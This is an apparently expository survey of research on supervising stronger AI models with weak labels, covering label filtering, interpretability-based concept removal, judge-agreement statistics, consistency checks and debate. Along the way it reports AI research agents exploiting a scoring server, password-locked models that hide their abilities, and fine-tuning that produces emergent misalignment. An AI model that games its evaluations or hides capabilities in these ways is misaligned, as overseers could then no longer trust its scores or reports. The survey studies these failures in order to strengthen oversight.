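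The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with supervisors as weak as GPT-2. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by varying amounts. When the smallest supervisor trained the largest student on 22 language tasks, the median PGR was about 25%. PGR was usually about 10% for predicting which chatbot response people preferred, which is worrying because that task is the most similar to how developers train assistants.

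#### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues raised the 25% to nearly 80% by letting the student disagree with its labels. If w is the supervisor's probability that a statement is true and f is the student's, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises f for differing from its target. The second target, f̂, is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. Training on both targets is equivalent to training on the single target (1 − α)w + αf̂. If the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student stays fairly confident that its supervisor is wrong. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student can learn what the task is from the labels before its own answers get much weight.

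The method requires a rough estimate of the proportion of statements that are true, because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch becomes 1. That suited these balanced datasets, but an overseer may not know the right proportion. Like the confidence rewards used in self-training, the loss also strengthens confident mistakes. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss gave only a slight improvement, though with α set to 0.2.

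Another concern is that GPT-4's training text contained human answers to many similar tasks, which could make its abilities unusually easy to draw out. The image experiment avoids this problem because its students had learned from images without labels. The better of the two students still recovered over half the gap.

### Anthropic's automated study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), reports an experiment in which AI agents searched for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to choose the better of two chatbot responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97 at a cost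 of about $18,000.

The agents had no correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Because the PGR was calculated from correct labels, those labels still guided the search, and the researchers acknowledge that the test set in effect became a validation set. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

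The most successful method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It combines weak labels with a label-free probe from contrast-consistent search:

1. Train a probe at each layer of the student, using the same two responses in both orders, and keep the layer with the lowest loss.
2. Choose the probe's sign so that it agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
3. Give an example a high weight if the probe and the weak label agree, and a very low one if they disagree.
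4. Fine-tune the student for one pass on examples drawn according to these weights.
5. Make small random changes to the student's trainable weights, and move towards those that make it more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places.
6. Repeat everything 16 times and average the predictions, leaving out extreme ones.

The second step determines the probe's sign without an answer key. Suppose the weak labels are right 65% of the time, the probe is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59% of examples. With its sign reversed, the probe would agree with the weak labels on only 41%, so the sign that gives more agreement is the correct one. Where the two agree, the weak label is right 0.52 / 0.59 = 88% of the time, so the third step also gives the student much more accurate labels.

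This depends on the errors being independent. If the supervisor and the probe both favour longer responses, they will agree on the same mistakes, and the method will treat those labels as the most reliable. The fifth step wouldn't correct this, because always preferring the longer response leads to the same choice when the responses swap places.

#### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers also tried two of the agents' methods on judging mathematics solutions and computer code, adjusting only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on answers the student gave before training, which were much weaker on code.

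A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to the full write-up, it was a different method with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the probe-based method would work on a production model.

### Deciding which weak labels to believe

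The method in the production trial treats the supervisor as a noisy channel, a source that sometimes passes on the wrong label. It starts with the untrained student's own preference between two responses, A and B, averaged over several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how often the supervisor makes each kind of error on examples of that type, and combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | label) ∝ P(label | A is better) × P(A is better)

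Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak label is B. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time on such examples, A gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and B gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so A is still more likely, at 63%. If the supervisor is wrong only 5% of the time, A's probability falls to 17%, so the method accepts the label.

The method has no correct labels for calculating the error rates, so it uses the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities, uses the student's new predictions to improve the estimates, and does this twice. The method depends on the student's initial preferences containing useful information. In the production trial, Wen and colleagues found these preferences too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped.

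#### Trust functions

The correctness probe from the trivia experiment is another way to filter labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from a supervisor's activations whether its answer is right. The student then trains only on the answers the network scores highest. The network needs labelled examples, but these can come from a different set of questions. For example, the researchers trained it on MMLU and used it to filter answers to science and common-sense questions.

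They measured success from the untrained student's accuracy, which makes it a stricter test than PGR. Across eight pairs of models, training on filtered labels gave between 93% and 114% of the improvement from correct labels. The filter's own contribution varied a great deal:

| Student | No training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
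| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The filter accounted for most of the gain for OLMo but added about one point for Qwen. The Qwen supervisor was right 52.6% of the time, so even the untrained Qwen student would have had a PGR of 0.78.

On chess puzzles, a student trained on filtered weak labels scored 44.1%, while one trained on the same number of correct labels scored 39.9%. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected, not from the weak labels themselves. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student still scored 43.6%. The filter had learned from labelled puzzles in the same collection, so this experiment did use labels from the target task.

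The scores became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. An overseer who wants a guarantee also needs labels from the target task. If r is the error rate among n labelled examples that pass the filter, the true rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the accepted labels are wrong, the overseer needs 150 labelled examples that pass, even if none of them contains an error. In the researchers' own test, about 16% of examples passed. At that rate, the overseer would have to label more than 900 examples to get 150 that pass.

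#### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Both methods try to find correct labels, but Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a supervisor's error rate doesn't determine what a student learns from it. They study linear students, which can learn some patterns exactly and others not at all. For the simplest kind, the student's average squared error is

A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error it would have with correct labels, e is the supervisor's error, and P keeps only the part of e that the student can learn. The student filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

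Unlabelled data can't always show which supervisor is better. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the questions, weak labels and trained students are identical but the true answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Methods that estimate several judges' accuracy from their agreement can't avoid this problem without further assumptions.

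A few correct labels from the target task can be enough to choose between supervisors. With m supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. An overseer with only fifty correct labels might therefore do better using them to choose between supervisors than training on them directly. The proofs cover only linear students, but the experiments with random and length-based errors suggest that the same effect occurs in fine-tuned language models.

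### Few good labels or many poor ones

Extra labels can compensate for random errors. In the probe that subtracts one average activation from another, random errors at rate p put some true statements in the false group and vice versa. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference between the averages shrinks to 1 − 2p of its correct size. At 30% errors, it is 0.4 of that size, so finding the direction equally precisely takes about 1 / 0.4² ≈ 6 times as many labels. If the errors all fall on long statements, the direction will partly measure length, and extra labels won't correct that.

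Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones under the same budget, assuming that a hard example costs twice as much to label. Training on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. They also tested the case where hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy examples became the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. A 20% error rate is realistic for difficult questions, since experts make more mistakes than that on some graduate-level science problems.

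Discarding doubtful labels doesn't always help. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Bringing out a hidden ability with a few demonstrations

If a model can already do a task but doesn't show it, training on a handful of good examples may be enough to bring out the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

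Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and solve mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations from one area often restored performance in others, and mathematics demonstrations from one difficulty level restored it at the other levels.

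Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they got. Human demonstrations might likewise fail to bring out a model's full ability on tasks where it is superhuman, so safety tests that use this kind of fine-tuning to find dangerous abilities might underestimate them.

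Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. It often recovered most of the ability, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward, as happened on mathematics problems with models trained to imitate Pythia 1B.

These results may make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they usually are, because the researchers trained most of the models directly to perform well with the password. In a small experiment with models that had the password from the start of their training, recovery took two to four times as many demonstrations.

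## Judging what a model represents instead of whether its answer is right

Training on easy or error-prone labels can produce models that agree on everything the overseer can check, even if only one of them would be right on harder questions. The overseer can still look inside each model to examine how it reaches its answers.

### Two classifiers with the same answers

Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The "direct translator" and the "human simulator" from the vault example are behaviourally identical on cases that people understand. The overseer knows the right answers only for inputs in the set, but wants to choose the classifier that will be accurate outside it. The overseer may use both classifiers' activations to choose. In the strict version of the problem, the overseer sees no inputs from outside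 the set. In an easier version, the overseer also has inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, but not the right answers.

Someone who inspects a model's internal representations can judge whether its reasons for an answer are relevant instead of whether the answer is right, which is sometimes much easier. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know whether a stranger is a nurse or a professor can still see that the model shouldn't base its answer on the word "she".

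### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier for gender would have fitted the labels perfectly.

Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of features:

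x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each feature has a direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x), which is 0 for most features on any given text. The offset b is constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to capture. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of text but no labels, because the autoencoder only has to reproduce x while keeping the strengths small.

Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

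1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change without each feature. If a feature has strength 3 and the loss falls by 0.4 for each unit of strength, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 1.2. The researchers kept the 67 features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
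3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
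| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Choosing the 55 features by their measured effect on gender accuracy, which requires those labels, worked no better than choosing them by inspection.

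The method still uses profession labels for the training biographies, and a person has to decide which features are relevant. In this case, the researchers had built the dataset, so they already knew that gender was the likely problem. Someone who didn't know what to look for might have missed a less obvious feature. The method also depends on features that people can understand. When Marks and colleagues tried it on individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

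Researchers have since turned this task into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, but the benchmark uses the gender labels that SHIFT avoids. In the procedure described in *AdaptiveK* (2025), a probe ranks the features by their association with gender, and the evaluator removes the top 10 or 20 without anyone having to read them. *Aligned Training* (2026) used the benchmark to compare two ways of training an autoencoder. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the better choice depended on how many features were active at once. The benchmark is a reasonable way to compare autoencoders, but an overseer without labels for the unwanted concept couldn't use its scores to choose one.

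#### Features that are as hard to judge as answers

SHIFT would probably fail on the two reporters in the vault example. Suppose one reporter relies on a feature for "true" and the other on a feature for "true according to well-informed people". Both features are active on the same texts wherever a person can check, so the overseer couldn't tell which is which by reading those texts, and judging the features would be as hard as judging the answers.

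One possible way around this is to study how a feature interacts with other features instead of which texts activate it. Another is to look for tasks on which the bad classifier has to represent something clearly out of place. For example, a classifier that reports what the vault's cameras will show must depend on features related to cameras, which a classifier that reports where the diamond is needs much less. Similarly, a feature for how knowledgeable the user is might reasonably affect the wording of an answer, but changing the answer from "yes" to "no" would be a warning sign.

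### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that already relies on the wrong features. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while a model trains, so that training can't build on it. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, each pass through the model replaces the activation h with

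h − (h · v)v

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4).

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the same kind of operation on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start recommending crimes. To find the relevant directions, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations had to come from how the prompts described the speaker.

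Without the intervention, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Removing the persona directions throughout training reduced this to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. That may be welcome when the data consist of bad advice, but it would defeat the purpose of fine-tuning on a useful task.

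Nadaf didn't need anyone to label answers as right or wrong, but did need to know that recklessness was the concept to remove. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, point out that people often don't know this in advance, since emergent misalignment itself came as a surprise. Their alternative, GRASP, looks for the unwanted concept in the effects of training:

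1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. For each weight matrix that changed, find the strongest single pattern in the change, uvᵀ, where v is the direction the pattern reads from and u is the direction it writes to.
3. Start again from the original model, and subtract from every gradient g its component along that pattern: g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The argument for the second step is that an unwanted persona leaves the strongest pattern because it is the same in every example, while a real task has many parts, such as different kinds of security flaw. GRASP removed all the misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code and kept 98% of its performance on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. GRASP also preserves the original model's existing use of the concept.

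The assumption could fail if the task is simple, because the strongest pattern might then be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern and judging whether to remove it, which requires human judgement, as SHIFT does. Nadaf's experiment gives another reason for caution, because removing the persona directions from the gradients instead of the activations had no effect. GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes, which may explain why it worked, but nobody has tested the two sets of directions on the same model.

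### Finding concepts nobody specified

Inspection can also start without a particular concept in mind. Marks and colleagues grouped passages of ordinary text by the activations or gradients they produced in Pythia-70M, then found the features behind the model's predictions in each group. This gave thousands of candidate behaviours. In one group, the model continues sequences, for example by predicting 4 after "A3 … A". It combines general features for counting upwards with narrow ones that respond to what followed the previous "A".

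Nobody had to label these behaviours, because the next word in the text served as the target. Some of the mechanisms matched ones earlier researchers had found by hand. The rest are hypotheses about what the model is doing, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these hypotheses as an open problem.

#### What a model was fine-tuned on

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and calculated

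δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens, averaged over the texts. They read these differences in two ways, neither of which requires a trained explainer such as an activation oracle. They inserted δ into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, to see which words came out, and they added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote.

One of the researchers' models had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When they added δ and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

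They then gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant the agent had found the general topic, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
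| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

The agent could propose a purpose without labels, but the grader had to have a description of the true purpose to judge the proposal. An overseer without that description would get a plausible account and have to test it by questioning the model.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to what the fine-tuning texts have in common. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. They also found little or no trace of the much broader training that turns a base model into an assistant. The method is good at exposing narrow fine-tuning, but it may miss a goal that a model acquired in ordinary training. For the same reason, hidden goals that researchers fine-tune into models may be unusually easy to find.

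Using CAFT to remove the average differences from the activations during fine-tuning shrank the traces only modestly. The agent identified the purpose about as well as before in two of the three models. Blocking a direction doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning the same content in another way.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A person can recognise gender or an obsession with cats when shown the right features, but a superhuman model might use concepts people have no name for. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a useful test because it plays better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its representations correspond to human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*), but that comparison starts from concepts people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues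 (2025) searched for new ones in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

#### Extracting and filtering the concepts

Before AlphaZero moves, it explores a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the line it preferred and a worse line from the same tree, and looked for a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that fit, they wanted the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which leaves most of its entries at zero. (An all-zero v would satisfy the inequality trivially, so a working version has to exclude it.) AlphaZero's own preference thus takes the place of a human label.

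To find advanced concepts, they used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
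- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct v from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on its own games, and again from those on grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

#### The human experiment

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

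| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough that a later queen sacrifice, which would otherwise have lost, put AlphaZero ahead.

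The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that studying the solutions may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. In the experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The concepts are also hard to identify, and Schut and colleagues concede that what two puzzles for the same concept have in common may not be clear.

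#### What chess supplies

The rules of chess determine who wins, so people can establish that AlphaZero plays better than they do even if they don't understand its moves. Schut and colleagues could therefore use its moves as the answer key for their puzzles. They also had grandmasters' games as a record of what people know, and a search tree that already separated good plans from worse ones.

In an open-ended field such as economic policy, researchers could still contrast the answers a language model prefers with those it rejects, and teach the resulting concept to an earlier version of the model. But both steps would work just as well if the concept were a persuasive mistake. The earlier version would learn to agree with the later one, so the concept would pass the teachability test, and experts who studied enough examples might learn it too. A chess player who learned a bad idea this way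 would start losing games, but an economic policy adviser might not discover the mistake for years, if ever.

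## Using agreement, consistency and debate in place of an answer key

An overseer who consults several economic advisers is more likely to notice a mistake than one who consults a single adviser, because the advisers may disagree. If the advisers' errors are independent, the overseer can also work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree, without knowing any of the correct answers.

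### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three AI judges answer a long list of yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Judge 1 is right with probability p₁, judge 2 with probability p₂ and judge 3 with probability p₃. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors, judges 1 and 2 agree at a rate of

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Let c₁₂ be twice this rate minus one. It is 0 for judges who agree half the time and 1 for judges who always agree, and a little algebra gives

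c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the terms for judges 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

The overseer can get everything on the right by counting agreements:

| Judges | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

For judge 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. The same calculation gives a p₂ of 0.8 and a p₃ of 0.7.

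But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and using it would make the three accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Judges who are usually wrong can agree exactly as often as judges who are usually right. The overseer therefore has to assume that the judges do better than chance, much as a user of contrast-consistent search has to choose the probe's sign.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces this approach back at least to Dawid and Skene (1979). Their model, as described in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), estimates how often each answer is correct, along with a separate table of error rates for each judge, so it can account for a judge who says "yes" too readily. It assumes that judges err independently given the correct answer, and it relies on the majority vote to determine which label corresponds to which answer.

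Shared errors can make the accuracy estimate badly wrong. Suppose 20% of the questions contain a trap that fools all three judges, and on the rest each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. Every pair agrees on all the trap questions and on 78% of the others, or 82.5% overall, so c is 0.65 and the formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 90%. Adding more judges who fall for the same traps wouldn't correct the estimate, because each new pair would agree just as often. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* explains that Dawid and Skene's way of reaching a single estimate doesn't work without independence.

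### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Errors were especially similar among models from the same company, and among accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

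Models that mark other models' work also favor models similar to themselves. When Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers, it accepted 71% of those from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

One can express the effect of shared errors as a number of independent votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

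k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy made up at most 11% of the panel's shortfall, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

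Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only about two judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Newer models still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by small open models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models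 also made many more errors, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

Calculating any of these correlations requires an answer key. Without one, an overseer sees only that the models often agree, which they would also do if they were all correct. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the models share before relying on a vote.

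#### When a vote is still worth taking

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Comparing voting with the best model is a little unfair, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. In Kohli's experiment, the most accurate judge was Qwen3-32B on one set of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another set of the same type. An overseer who can't tell which model is best may reasonably prefer the vote.

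Agreement between different models can also be much more informative than agreement among one model's own answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to choose among 12 answers written by a single model. This method beat every other selection method that didn't use the answer key on all the benchmarks with room for improvement. On one of them, it was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the single model's answers. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes the improvement to different models' errors being less correlated, so the method should lose its advantage on questions where the models all make the same mistake.

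Forecasting may be one such area. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Unforeseeable events always cause some correlation in forecasting errors, among people as well as models.

### Checking whether answers can all be right

An overseer can also check whether one model's answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose a model gives a bill a 30% chance of becoming law by June and a 20% chance of becoming law by December. If the bill becomes law by June, it has also become law by December, so the December probability can't be lower. The overseer therefore knows before the vote that at least one forecast is wrong, and because the December forecast is 10 points lower than the June one, at least one must be off by 5 points or more.

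Anyone who can bet at the model's odds can make a guaranteed profit from the same gap. The bettor sells the model a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if the bill passes by June, and buys one from it for 20 cents that pays $1 if the bill passes by December. The bettor keeps the 10-cent difference if the bill passes by June, because the two payouts cancel, and also if it hasn't passed by December, because neither ticket pays. If it passes between June and December, the bettor makes $1.10. Researchers can use the size of the guaranteed profit to compare violations of different rules.

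Fluri and colleagues looked for violations in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The first two results are errors under the rules of chess and the definition of a record. The bail result is an error only if a longer criminal record should never help a defendant, which is a reasonable principle but still a judgement.

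A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, and consistent answers can all be wrong. Forecasts of 90% by June and 95% by December pass the check even if the bill has no chance of becoming law. Semantic entropy has the same weakness. Training a model to be consistent may remove the violations without removing the errors behind them. An overseer can therefore use consistency checks to reject a model's answers, but shouldn't accept answers just because they pass.

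### Paying for reports that predict other reports

An overseer who decides how to reward answers, as well as analysing them, can try to make honest reporting the best strategy. Peer prediction does this by rewarding respondents whose reports help predict what others report.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models. An "expert" model predicts model B's answer, first without and then with model A's answer, and the method scores A by how much its answer improves the prediction. For example, suppose the expert gives a 40% chance that B will say a drug is safe, then raises it to 80% after reading A's answer. If B does say the drug is safe, A's score is log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69. These scores can rank models or serve as a training signal, and the researchers report that the method resists deception by strong models.

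In an earlier version for people, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), respondents give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. If 40% say "yes" but respondents predicted 25% on average, "yes" scores log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 and "no" scores log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view then expects it to be more common than others predict, so reporting it honestly has the highest expected score.

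Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by deviating alone, but it isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone reports the opposite of what they believe and adjusts their predictions to match, "yes" and "no" swap places in the formula and everyone earns the same as if they had been honest. This is the same ambiguity as the two square roots in the agreement formula, because neither calculation uses what the words mean.

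Respondents can also coordinate on something unrelated to the truth. People usually need to communicate to do this, but language models trained on similar text may do it by accident. If they all share the misconception that the drug is safe, each model's answer helps predict the others', so they all score well.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so the judge can identify the right answer without being able to find it alone. Even if the debaters tend to make the same mistakes, one of them still has a reason to look for a flaw that both would otherwise miss. The judge doesn't need an answer key, but researchers have often used one to set up the debate.

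#### Debaters with assigned answers

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters, not the judges, could read. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the best wrong one. Both could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

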